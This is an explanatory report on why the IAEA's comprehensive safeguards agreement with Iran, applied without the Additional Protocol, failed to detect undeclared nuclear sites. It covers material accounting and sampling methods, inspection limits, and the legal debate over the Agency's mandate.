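# Why comprehensive safeguards without the Additional Protocol missed Iran's undeclared nuclear sites

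## Nuclear safeguards and Iran's obligations under them

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and reports through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their nuclear material out of weapons. The IAEA, an intergovernmental body in Vienna, calls itself "the Agency" in its documents. Iran accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material in 1974. For 29 years the IAEA did not cite Iran for any breach, as *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (Hibbs, 2015) recounts. In February 2003 it confirmed that Iran had secretly developed the technical basis for enriching uranium on an industrial scale, and soon afterwards it found that Iran had also separated plutonium without reporting it. Iran could keep a clean record and a hidden programme for so long in large part because of the safeguards terms it had agreed to.

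### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Those terms go back to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five nuclear-weapon states are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Hibbs counted 186 of these in 2015, including Iran.

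The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) summarises the obligations of members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them (Article I). The non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept IAEA safeguards to verify this (Article III). In exchange, they keep their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all members agree to facilitate trade in equipment, materials and know-how (Article IV). All members also agree to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI).

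The two sides have never agreed on whether the exchange is fair. After 2003 Iran built much of its diplomacy on Article IV and, as Hibbs describes, presented itself as a victim of discrimination by the United States and other advanced nuclear powers. No article of the treaty forbids a non-nuclear-weapon state to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which helps Iran's argument. An enrichment plant in Iran is therefore not a breach in itself. Iran commits a breach if it handles nuclear material without reporting it as agreed, or uses the material for weapons. Inspectors who find a sensitive plant have to establish what the state does with the material there and whether it has reported all of it.

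The IAEA's founding Statute entered into force in July 1957, before the NPT existed. It requires the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its own help serves no military purpose. The Statute also allows the IAEA to apply safeguards where states ask for them. The NPT's drafters used that power instead of writing inspection rights into the treaty, so each non-nuclear-weapon state has to conclude a separate agreement with the IAEA. Inspectors rely on Iran's agreement for access to its facilities.

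IAEA staff under the Director General carry out inspections, and the 35-member Board of Governors makes the political decisions. The Board can report a state to the United Nations Security Council. Under Article 19 of Iran's agreement, it can do so if it finds that the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been ...". It does not need proof that Iran has built a bomb or that material is missing. Diversion means moving material from peaceful use to weapons or to unknown purposes.

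### Nuclear material, enrichment and plutonium

Safeguards apply to nuclear material, so the definition of that material determines much of what inspectors see. The Statute defines two classes. *Source material* means natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, including the concentrate that a mill makes from ore, but not the ore itself. *Special fissionable material* means plutonium-239, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233 (isotopes are atoms of one element that differ in mass). Centrifuges, blueprints, half-finished buildings and laboratories that have never held any uranium are not nuclear material.

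Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In Iran's chosen method, operators turn uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235, and the operators repeat the step through long chains of machines. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

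Those percentages make reactor fuel look further from a bomb than it is. Natural uranium contains roughly 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Enrichment to 4.5% leaves about 21, enrichment to 20% leaves four, and enrichment to 90% leaves one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has therefore removed most of the unwanted atoms, and the same kind of machine can remove most of the rest.

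Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in any uranium-fueled reactor when an atom of uranium-238 captures a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. The operators then have to separate it chemically from the rest of the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive. This step is called reprocessing, and a state can test it on a small scale long before it builds a reprocessing plant.

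### The agreement of 1974

Iran joined the IAEA in 1959 and the NPT in 1970. It signed its safeguards agreement on 19 June 1973, and the agreement entered into force on 15 May 1974. The IAEA published it as INFCIRC/214, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974).

Iran's agreement is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so it applies to all of the state's nuclear material in peaceful activities. Some other IAEA agreements cover only the reactors, equipment or batches of fuel they list. Iran got no special terms. Since 1972, states have based their comprehensive agreements on INFCIRC/153, a model text that the Board approved in April 1971. Most of the weaknesses in Iran's agreement are therefore also in the others, which is the main reason the Iranian case has drawn attention well beyond Iran.

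In Article 1, the central commitment of its safeguards agreement, Iran accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Article 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all this material.

The procedures that follow are narrower, and they begin with what Iran reports. Iran had to send an initial report on all its nuclear material by the end of June 1974, thirty days after the end of the month in which the agreement entered into force. The IAEA drew up an inventory from that report and updates it using Iran's later reports and its own checks. Article 8 limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs for its work, and Article 4 requires it to avoid hampering Iran's economic and technological development. The procedures do not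 cover mining or ore processing, and the full controls apply only once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Article 28 states the objective as the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities" of material (each roughly enough for one bomb) and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection.

Iran's safeguards agreement covers all of its nuclear material, but the verification procedures mostly apply to material Iran has declared. Governments have argued for years about how far the word "all" obliges the IAEA to look for undeclared material. In its glossary, the IAEA interprets the scope of such agreements as extending beyond what a state has declared, but the glossary has no legal status, according to its foreword.

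### Correctness and completeness

Specialists judge whether a state's declaration is honest by its *correctness* (whether what the state declared is true) and its *completeness* (whether it declared everything it had to).

An auditor can test whether a firm's accounts are correct by adding up the columns, comparing invoices with bank statements and counting the stock in the warehouse. Sampling half the entries gives the auditor a fair chance of catching a false one. But if the directors also rent a second warehouse and pay for it from a bank account that is missing from the books, the auditor won't find it even by checking every entry. Finding it takes something from outside the books, such as a supplier's records, a tip from an employee, or permission to walk round the neighbourhood and try the doors.

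Checking whether a state's declaration is correct can sometimes also reveal that it is incomplete. If a state takes uranium from a declared store to supply a secret site, inspectors can detect the shortfall by comparing the store with its accounts. But if the state secretly imports uranium or processes its own ore, the accounts for its declared material can still balance.

In every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA now aims to verify that the state's declarations are both correct and complete. Its objectives include detecting undeclared production at declared facilities, undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state, and the diversion of declared material. The 1971 model agreement permitted the IAEA to verify completeness as well as correctness, Hibbs writes, but the IAEA used to pay less attention to completeness, and inspectors mostly went to facilities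 that the state itself had declared.

The IAEA's glossary uses "undeclared" only for material, activities and facilities that a state was obliged to declare and did not. In the broader and more common usage, an undeclared site is any place with nuclear material or related activity that the state has not reported, whether or not it yet had to. The difference matters for Iran because a state can put up a building for a nuclear purpose well before it has to report it, and until then keeping the building secret is not illegal.

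### Iran's legal position since 1974

The IAEA's member states responded to the gap in completeness with the Additional Protocol, a treaty based on a 1997 model that widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. Joining is voluntary, and Iran signed its Protocol but never ratified it. Instead, Iran twice applied the terms provisionally, that is, before the treaty had entered into force, and stopped both times.

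| Date | What changed | What Iran applied from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1974 | Comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force | Agreement alone |
| 18 December 2003 | Iran signed the Additional Protocol and went on to apply it without ratification | Agreement and Protocol |
| February 2006 | Iran stopped applying the Protocol | Agreement alone |
| 16 January 2016 | Iran resumed provisional application | Agreement and Protocol |
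| 23 February 2021 | Iran stopped again | Agreement alone |

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force continuously for more than fifty years, and Iran has applied the Protocol for a little over seven of them. This makes it possible to compare what inspectors learned with and without the Protocol under the same agreement. The comparison is rough because Iran took up the Protocol when relations with its negotiating partners were improving and dropped it when they worsened, so its general willingness to cooperate rose and fell along with its use of the Protocol.

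Under Article 26, the agreement lasts as long as Iran remains a party to the NPT. Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) that Iranian members of parliament were debating an exit in November 2026. In practice, the agreement has largely stopped working. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors have visited only Bushehr. The IAEA therefore cannot currently verify even the correctness of Iran's declarations. In its report of 13 November 2026, quoted by Hürriyet Daily News in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the Agency admitted it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted none of its declared material.

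Iran maintains that it is in full compliance. In a statement that the news site Tabnak published as *توضیح تفصیلی رضا نجفی درباره اجرای پادمان در ایران*, its mission in Vienna argues that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime and rejects the Director General's position that Iran cannot suspend the agreement's implementation under any circumstances. The agreement contains no clause on war, but Article 76(d) covers "unusual circumstances" in which Iran concludes that it must limit access further. In that case, Iran and the IAEA have to agree promptly on arrangements that still let the IAEA do its job, a requirement that is hard to reconcile with a unilateral halt.

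The present breakdown in safeguards differs from the one that came to light in 2003. Today inspectors mostly know which sites they cannot enter, although the Los Angeles Times reports that the IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Before 2003 they did not know that some sites existed. This may be because Iran had no duty, or no duty yet, to report a given site. Inspectors may also have suspected a site but had no right to visit it, or had the right but not known where to look. These problems need different remedies. Negotiators can write a duty to report or a right of access into a treaty, but the first lead to a hidden building often has to come from someone who has seen it. The question for each part of Iran's programme that stayed hidden is therefore how far each of these problems contributed.

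## How inspectors check declared nuclear material

Inspectors start from the nuclear material a state has reported, follow it through the state's plants and check at intervals that it is still there. The procedure comes from INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for Iran's safeguards agreement. An imaginary plant illustrates the procedure. It makes fuel for power reactors in a state with a new safeguards agreement and holds 15,000 kg of uranium enriched to 4.5% on the day of the first report.

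### From the first report to a set of accounts

The initial report required by paragraph 62 of the model agreement lists the fuel plant's 15,000 kg and any nuclear material the state holds elsewhere. The IAEA uses these figures as opening balances.

The state also sends design information covering each plant's purpose, capacity, location and layout, the route nuclear material takes through it, and the operator's methods for measuring the material and taking stock. Inspectors may visit to compare the building with the description. If the state considers some of this information particularly sensitive, it can insist that the IAEA study it on the state's premises. For existing plants, the state provides the information while it and the IAEA discuss the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed rules that accompany an agreement. These rules also set the deadline for reporting new plants, which later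 mattered a great deal in Iran.

The IAEA uses the design information to divide plants into *material balance areas*. It draws the boundaries so that the operator can measure all nuclear material that crosses them and take stock of all the material inside. A power reactor usually forms a single area (IAEA, 1985). Inspectors check the fuel in the fresh-fuel store, the reactor core and the used-fuel pond, as well as the fuel that arrives and leaves. The IAEA also selects *strategic points*, where inspectors will take key measurements or install equipment.

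The operator of a nuclear facility keeps accounts for each material balance area, and the state uses them to prepare reports for the IAEA. An inventory change report lists receipts, shipments and other changes, and is due within 30 days after the end of the month in which they occurred. After each stocktaking, the state has 30 days to send a material balance report, which compares the stock with the accounts. The IAEA keeps a parallel set of accounts and matches the shipments that one area or country reports against the receipts reported at the other end. This can reveal an import that only the exporter reported, but not a delivery that both countries left out.

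### What inspectors do on site

Inspectors start with ad hoc inspections, which they use to verify the initial report and any changes since then, and later to check material that enters or leaves the country. Until the two sides have agreed on the strategic points, inspectors may go anywhere that the initial report, or a related inspection, indicates there is nuclear material.

After that, most of the checking happens in routine inspections. According to the IAEA booklet, inspectors first check the operator's accounts for gaps and arithmetical errors, and compare them with the state's reports and the plant's operating records. For example, they can estimate how much plutonium a reactor's fuel should contain from the reactor's running time and power output. They then update the accounts to work out how much material should be in the plant that day.

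Next they check the material itself. They count fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods), read the serial numbers and test a random sample with radiation detectors in case some are dummies. They cannot count powders, pellets and liquids, so they weigh the containers, measure their radiation and send samples to the IAEA's laboratory for chemical analysis.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal on a container or a reactor cover shows whether anyone has opened it, so inspectors often do not need to measure the contents again. Used reactor fuel leaves its pond only in a large, heavy cask. A camera over the pond records every cask, and inspectors compare the number in the footage with the number in the operator's records. If a seal is broken or a camera fails, inspectors may have to measure the material again, although neither event proves that anything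 is missing.

An operator might try to hide missing fuel by borrowing some from another plant. The IAEA can counter this by inspecting both plants at the same time.

The IAEA sends the state a statement of the results after each inspection. After each verified stocktaking, it also sends its conclusions, which include the amount of material unaccounted for in each material balance area and the margin of error. Under paragraph 30 of the IAEA model agreement, this figure is the technical conclusion of the agency's verification.

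### How much material, and how soon

The model agreement aims at the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, but gives no number for either "timely" or "significant". The IAEA set the numbers later and, in its 1985 booklet, attributed them to technical and political judgement and to consensus. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses during processing, so it differs from a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction.

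The timing of inspections depends on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA estimates these conversion times in its glossary, assuming that the state has already built and tested everything it would need.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound, 1–3 months in used fuel |
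| High-enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90% | Same as for plutonium |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235, or about 1,670 kg of uranium at 4.5% | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

Inspectors therefore visit stores of separated plutonium far more often than those of natural uranium. In 1985 the IAEA aimed to check unirradiated plutonium and high-enriched uranium at least every four weeks, and low-enriched and natural uranium once a year. Four weeks is longer than the 7–10 days a state would need to convert plutonium metal. The IAEA acknowledged that its working goals sometimes fell short of the ideal because they also had to reflect its resources and the conditions at each plant.

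### The material balance

The arithmetic rests on the fact that matter does not vanish. For each material balance area and each period between two stocktakings, the IAEA calculates:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

(In a reactor, the accounts also have to include the plutonium that forms in the fuel and the uranium that the reactor consumes.)

Suppose the fuel plant starts the year with its 15,000 kg, receives 50,000 kg and ships 48,000 kg. According to its records, 17,000 kg should remain. At the stocktaking the operator finds 16,900 kg, so 100 kg is unaccounted for.

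A difference of 100 kg need not be a concern in a plant that handles powder, because scales and chemical analyses are slightly inaccurate and some powder sticks to the equipment. If the plant handled only sealed fuel assemblies, the difference should be exactly zero, and a single missing assembly would call for an investigation. The IAEA glossary lists the expected measurement uncertainty for various types of plant as a standard deviation (a measure of the typical size of chance errors). For uranium fuel fabrication it is 0.3%, or 150 kg of the 50,000 kg that passed through this plant. Inspectors commonly treat a difference as significant if it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero, here 300 or 450 kg, so 100 kg is well below either threshold.

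If someone had taken a significant quantity, about 1,670 kg, the missing amount would have been more than eleven standard deviations. A thief could instead take 200 kg a year and stay below the 300 kg threshold in most years, so the IAEA also adds up the results over several periods. After nine years, the thief would have 1,800 kg. Chance errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total would only triple, to 450 kg. The loss would then be four standard deviations, which is easy to detect. Adding up the results works less well if the errors all go in the same direction, for example because a scale always reads slightly high.

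Large plutonium plants are harder to check. The glossary's figure for plutonium reprocessing is 1%, so in a plant that separates 800 kg of plutonium a year, the standard deviation is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. If inspectors set the alarm at two standard deviations, a loss of 8 kg will trigger it only about one time in six. Inspectors cannot rule out such a loss from the annual balance alone, but closing the balance more often helps, as do cameras and seals.

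Now suppose the state builds a second plant in another town and feeds it 50,000 kg of natural uranium that it bought abroad and never reported. That is five significant quantities. The declared plant's opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock are the same as before:

15,000 + 50,000 − 48,000 − 16,900 = 100 kg

The result is still 100 kg. More accurate scales would reduce the 150 kg uncertainty but would not help find the second plant, because none of its uranium enters the calculation. The IAEA cannot calculate the second plant's own material balance without figures from that plant.

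An undeclared plant can change the balance of declared material only if material passes between it and a declared plant. The IAEA's 1985 booklet described the agency's task in similar terms, as verifying that no nuclear material flowed between the plants open to inspectors and activities that the state had failed to submit. However, some flows leave the balance unchanged. An operator could put undeclared uranium into a declared reactor, irradiate it and remove it with the plutonium formed inside. The accounts for the reactor's declared fuel would still add up. To detect this, inspectors would have to notice an unreported shutdown, find the extra material during a visit or see something suspicious on film.

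### Sampling the declared stock

The material balance can also miss material removed from the declared plant, because the operator supplies all the figures. Suppose the closing stock of 16,900 kg is in 100 drums. Each drum holds 169 kg of uranium, including about 7.6 kg of uranium-235, so ten drums hold just over one significant quantity. If the operator empties ten drums but keeps listing them as full, the books still show 16,900 kg in stock and 100 kg unaccounted for. Inspectors can detect this only by measuring drums themselves.

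They do not have to measure all of them. If they pick *n* drums at random from a list of *N*, each falsified drum has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The chance that all *d* falsified drums escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. The inspectors decide what chance of missing them all they will accept, call it β, and solve for *n*:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

If ten of 100 drums are falsified and the inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing all ten, *n* is 25.9, so they measure 26 drums. The exact chance of missing all ten is then about 4%, so the formula is slightly conservative here.

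The number of items inspectors must measure depends heavily on how many a diverter would have to falsify. If a single container held a whole significant quantity, inspectors would have to measure 95 out of 100 to have the same confidence. The number also depends on how much certainty the IAEA wants. The IAEA glossary lists low, medium and high verification levels of 20%, 50% and 90%, which require samples of 3, 7 and 21 for the hundred drums.

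The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a falsified drum when they measure it. An empty drum is easy to recognise, but the operator could instead collect the same total by removing a tenth of the uranium from every drum. A quick radiation test might not reveal such a small shortfall. The IAEA therefore divides its samples among several methods, using rapid tests to find empty or dummy items and precise measurements to find small shortfalls.

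The *N* in the formula is the number of items the operator listed. Even if inspectors measure all 100 drums on the list, they learn nothing about an unlisted drum in another town.

### The limits on routine access

Paragraph 76(c) of the IAEA model agreement restricts routine inspections to the records and the strategic points named in the Subsidiary Arrangements. Inspectors cannot enter a neighboring building on a routine inspection unless it contains a strategic point. For wider access, the IAEA needs a special inspection, which begins with consultations with the state.

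Paragraphs 78 to 82 require the IAEA to keep the number, intensity and duration of routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. They also cap how often inspectors come and how much time they spend, based on how much material a plant holds or handles in a year. This is measured in *effective kilograms*, a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, as does 10,000 kg of natural uranium. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment.

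A plant with five effective kilograms or less, which can be as much as 50 tonnes of natural uranium (five significant quantities), gets at most one routine inspection a year. A reactor or sealed store gets up to 50 man-days of inspection a year. A man-day means one inspector with access to the plant for up to eight hours. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the annual ceiling is 450 man-days or 30 × √E, whichever is higher, where E is the number of effective kilograms. A plant with 900 effective kilograms therefore has a ceiling of 900 man-days. In practice the IAEA agreed on much less with most states. According to the IAEA booklet, the ceilings for all nuclear activities under safeguards totalled about 43,000 man-days in 1982, and the agreed effort was about a quarter of that.

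Inspectors must normally give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting plants with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week's notice for most others, but they may carry out some routine inspections unannounced. The state can object to individual inspectors before or after their appointment, and can send its own representatives along with them as long as this does not delay their work.

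States had commercial reasons to want such limits. Inspections could cause a fuel maker in a non-nuclear-weapon state to lose production time or trade secrets, while the NPT did not require a competitor in the United States to admit inspectors. To address this worry, the model agreement requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets and avoid delaying the construction or operation of plants. Inspectors may not run equipment in a plant or give orders to its staff. If a state asks, the IAEA can draw a separate material balance area around a commercially sensitive step in a process. Under paragraph 82, a state that thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular plants can call for consultations.

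These limits hinder checks on declared material less than one might expect. The IAEA chooses strategic points that, under normal conditions, give it all the information it needs to follow the material through the plant. Inspectors also sensibly spend most of their time on plutonium and high-enriched uranium. The IAEA and operators found a compromise between secrecy and inspection even for the halls where centrifuges enrich uranium. At plants that declare enrichment of no more than 5%, inspectors may enter the halls at short notice, a limited number of times a year, to check that the operator is not enriching further than declared.

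Under the same rules, a state that declares only one small research reactor and a few stores receives few routine inspections, however much uranium it processes in secret. The ceiling on inspections rises with the amount of declared material, and the strategic points are in declared plants. The IAEA wrote in 1985 that the model agreement contained no specific procedures for verifying that the initial report was complete, an omission it called "both noteworthy and easy to understand".

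## Whether the agreement also requires a search for undeclared material

For about two decades the omission attracted little attention. Inspectors checked each declared plant separately to confirm that its material was still there. They also looked for secret production inside those plants, especially at research reactors, but did not check whether the state had nuclear material elsewhere, as Laura Rockwood recalls in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Rockwood, who worked at the IAEA from 1985 to 2013 and was later a section head in its legal office, regards this limit as a habit that the law never required. Other lawyers think the inspectors were doing what states had agreed to, and the dispute goes back to Iraq.

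### Iraq in 1991

Iraq worked secretly on nuclear weapons while receiving IAEA inspectors under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave the IAEA much wider rights there than any safeguards agreement does, and inspectors uncovered a large weapons programme. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) explains how Iraq had hidden the programme from them.

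Iraq did some of its undeclared work at the Al Tuwaitha research centre, where it had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. In other buildings on the site, which inspectors had never visited, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium from uranium they had irradiated without reporting it. They also made the uranium compounds needed for enrichment and tested electromagnetic separators, which use magnets to sort uranium isotopes. The IAEA could not enter these buildings on routine inspections because none contained a strategic point. Iraq built its production plants at other sites, which it had not declared.

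Checking the declared material against Iraq's accounts would not have exposed the secret programme either. Iraq properly declared the uranium concentrate it had bought from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse it. For the secret programme, it produced more than 100 tons of its own concentrate at Al Qaim and fed it to an undeclared conversion plant at Al Jesira. Iraq did not have to report this concentrate because it was not yet pure enough for the full controls to apply.

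Some of what Iraq hid was legal at the time. Iraq should have declared the plants at Al Jesira and Al Tarmiya, which were already running with nuclear material. But a large centrifuge plant at Al Furat was still being built, and the detailed rules attached to Iraq's agreement did not firmly require it to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

The IAEA's members broadly agreed that inspectors should do more to find undeclared material, but they disagreed about whether this was a new task or one the IAEA had always had.

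### The dispute over "all"

Article 2 of Iran's agreement, which repeats paragraph 2 of the model, obliges the IAEA to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in Iran's peaceful activities, "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". Rockwood relies on the word "all" to argue that the IAEA must also search for undeclared material, while her opponents rely on the quoted phrase to dispute this.

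Rockwood argues that if the IAEA has to ensure that safeguards cover all the material, it has to ask whether the state has declared all of it. Her best evidence comes from the negotiations of 1970–71, when one government proposed that inspection should be "concerned solely with the material reported upon by the state concerned". The negotiators rejected this proposal and chose something wider. This evidence is limited because treaty lawyers use drafting history mainly to confirm a reading or settle an ambiguity, and because the negotiators who rejected a ban on looking further did not write procedures for doing so.

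Article 19 supports the same reading. It allows the Board to report a state if the IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material the state should have declared but did not.

Article 2 refers to "peaceful" activities because the NPT does not forbid non-explosive military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine propulsion, and the model agreement lets states withdraw material for them under separate arrangements with the IAEA. The word does not exempt material in a secret bomb programme. If it did, a state could escape safeguards by breaking the NPT, which would make the agreement pointless.

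Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, made the opposing case in *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (Arms Control Law, 2012), a response to the Director General's August 2012 report on Iran. In that report, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had not diverted its declared material, but said it could not give credible assurance about undeclared material and therefore could not conclude that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful activities. Joyner argued that the IAEA's mandate covered only the finding on declared material, and that by this standard Iran was in full compliance.

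Joyner reasons that "the terms of this Agreement" are the procedures in the rest of the document. Under these procedures, the state keeps records and sends reports, and inspectors verify them at agreed points with as little disturbance as possible. He reads the purpose in Article 2 and the tools in the later articles together as the mandate, so the IAEA has only the tasks that the agreement gives it the means to carry out. He also asks why states would have negotiated the Additional Protocol, with its wider declarations and access, if the IAEA already had the authority to look for undeclared material.

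The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* then ran a three-round debate between Joyner and two critics. The critics were Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, and Andreas Persbo, who headed VERTIC, a verification research group in London. In *“All” materials means all materials* (2012), Ford accused Joyner of rewriting Article 2 so that it covered only what Iran chose to declare. On that reading, he argued, Iran would never have breached its agreement, even while it was secretly converting uranium and separating plutonium.

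In the debate's second round, which Ford (2012) reproduced in *IAEA Legal Standards*, Joyner accepted that the IAEA had properly found Iran in non-compliance in 2004, but claimed that Iran had since corrected it. One can consistently hold that Iran broke its duty to report and that inspectors had no mandate to look for the breach. But this would be a strange arrangement, because inspectors could act on a state's failure to report only if they found it by chance or someone else exposed it.

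Joyner also had a fair complaint that Ford had replaced the words about the agreement's terms with an ellipsis when quoting Article 2. But restoring those words does not prove Joyner right, because the terms include special inspections, under which the IAEA can seek access to places outside routine inspection. In the final round, which Ford also reproduced, Persbo asked why the IAEA would need this power if the agreement covered only declared material. One possible answer is that inspectors who find a shortage at a declared plant may need to search a neighbouring building for the missing material. That would explain part of the power, but the clause on special inspections applies whenever the IAEA lacks the information to carry out its responsibilities, and is not limited to shortages of declared material.

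Ford agrees with Rockwood that the IAEA has had a duty since 1974 to verify that Iran's declarations are complete, but he puts more emphasis on how poorly the agreement equips the agency to do so. He argues that states negotiated the Protocol because the IAEA already had this duty but its tools were too weak. Rockwood gives much the same answer to Joyner's question about the Protocol.

Auditors accept duties that they may lack adequate tools to fulfil, although Joyner calls such a duty absurd. If an auditor who must give an opinion on a firm's accounts cannot get into one of its warehouses, the auditor states that the evidence was insufficient, rather than certifying the accounts or treating the warehouse as outside the audit. The IAEA did the same in its 2012 report on Iran.

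The dispute affects what may follow from such a statement. Under Joyner's reading, nothing may follow, since the IAEA was never supposed to give the assurance. Ford reads the agreement as allowing the Board to report the state to the Security Council under Article 19, but he sees a danger for honest governments. Without the Protocol, the IAEA might have to report states more often than they deserve, simply because it could not see enough.

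The IAEA has not applied Article 19 so mechanically. Its statement for 2011, which the lawyer Pierre-Emmanuel Dupont quoted in a comment on Arms Control Law, covered 61 states that had comprehensive agreements but no Protocol in force. For these states, the IAEA concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful activities. It added only for Iran that it could not give assurance about undeclared material. Dupont took this as a sign that the IAEA was holding Iran to a special standard, derived from resolutions of the Board and the Security Council. Iran's record of concealment gave the IAEA a reason to treat it differently, but the IAEA did not report states just because this assurance was missing.

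Persbo sided with Ford on the main question. He pointed out in Ford's reprint that the Director General had confirmed only that Iran had not diverted declared material, not that all safeguarded material there was in peaceful use, as Joyner claimed. Persbo also cited the latest safeguards resolution of the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all IAEA members, which called for verification of both correctness and completeness. He could find no state, including Iran, that had objected to the wording. He thought the three of them had spent too long on a rather simple point, and would have preferred to discuss whether the Board gave Iran "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it, as Article 19 requires, before reporting Iran in 2006.

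Commenters on Joyner's post raised a more basic objection, that nobody can prove something is absent from a whole country. Rockwood grants this. Hans Blix, Director General in the 1990s, had told the Board that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance. But inspectors can look for signs of undeclared work and report how thoroughly they searched. They did so in Iraq in 2003, found none and correctly concluded, with high confidence, that Iraq had not revived its weapons programme.

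### The Board's decisions from 1991 to 1995

The two sides also disagree about what IAEA members decided after Iraq. Rockwood stresses that the Board was calling for checks on completeness well before anyone contemplated the Additional Protocol, so the duty cannot have come from the Protocol. Her chronology is slightly too simple, because the idea of a supplementary treaty also arose early. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a January 1992 paper in which IAEA staff proposed wider reporting of nuclear material and equipment, recognised that this would need new legal authority, and asked the Board to request a protocol, though a much narrower one than states later adopted.

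In September 1991 the Board and the General Conference asked the Director General to verify the correctness and completeness of South Africa's inventory. South Africa had just joined the NPT after running enrichment plants outside safeguards. Its government let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary, and they investigated a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, beneath a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. In 1993 South Africa disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The IAEA eventually found no indication that the inventory was incomplete.

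The South African request shows what members thought the IAEA's job was under a standard comprehensive agreement. Because South Africa gave the IAEA access voluntarily, the request shows much less about what a reluctant state must accept.

In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the IAEA's right to carry out special inspections and to ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful activities is under safeguards. It added that special inspections "should only occur on rare occasions". It did not mention intelligence from member states, which the staff's proposal had discussed at length, and Germany and Belgium complained about the omission. A year later, in a resolution on North Korea, the Board stressed that it was essential to verify the correctness and assess the completeness of that country's initial report.

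According to the best-known text, a statement from March 1995, the safeguards system should provide for verification of "the correctness and completeness of States' declarations", to give credible assurance that states have not diverted declared material and have no undeclared activities. From 2010 the Director General cited this statement in his reports on Iran as evidence that the Board had confirmed the wider mandate.

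Joyner looked up the reference and found the Board's chairman reading out his own summary. He shows on Arms Control Law that the Philippine delegate complained that the chairman had consulted only some of the Board's members, that China objected to parts of the wording, and that the meeting ended without a vote. He called the Director General's claim false. A commenter who signed herself Marianne replied that the Board had approved the statement at its next meeting, which Joyner seems to have overlooked. Rosenthal and colleagues also present the statement as the Board's own.

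The absence of a vote also does little to support his argument. The Board often decides by accepting a chairman's summary, and Rockwood notes that it did so when it found Iraq and Romania in non-compliance.

The rest of his statement is better supported. The Board was considering a package of measures to strengthen safeguards, and it expressly took no decision on any specific measure or on its legal basis. Rosenthal and colleagues recount that, during the same debate, the IAEA's own staff warned against reading more authority into safeguards agreements than they clearly implied. The staff explained that each agreement was a treaty between the IAEA and a state, so the IAEA could not interpret it alone.

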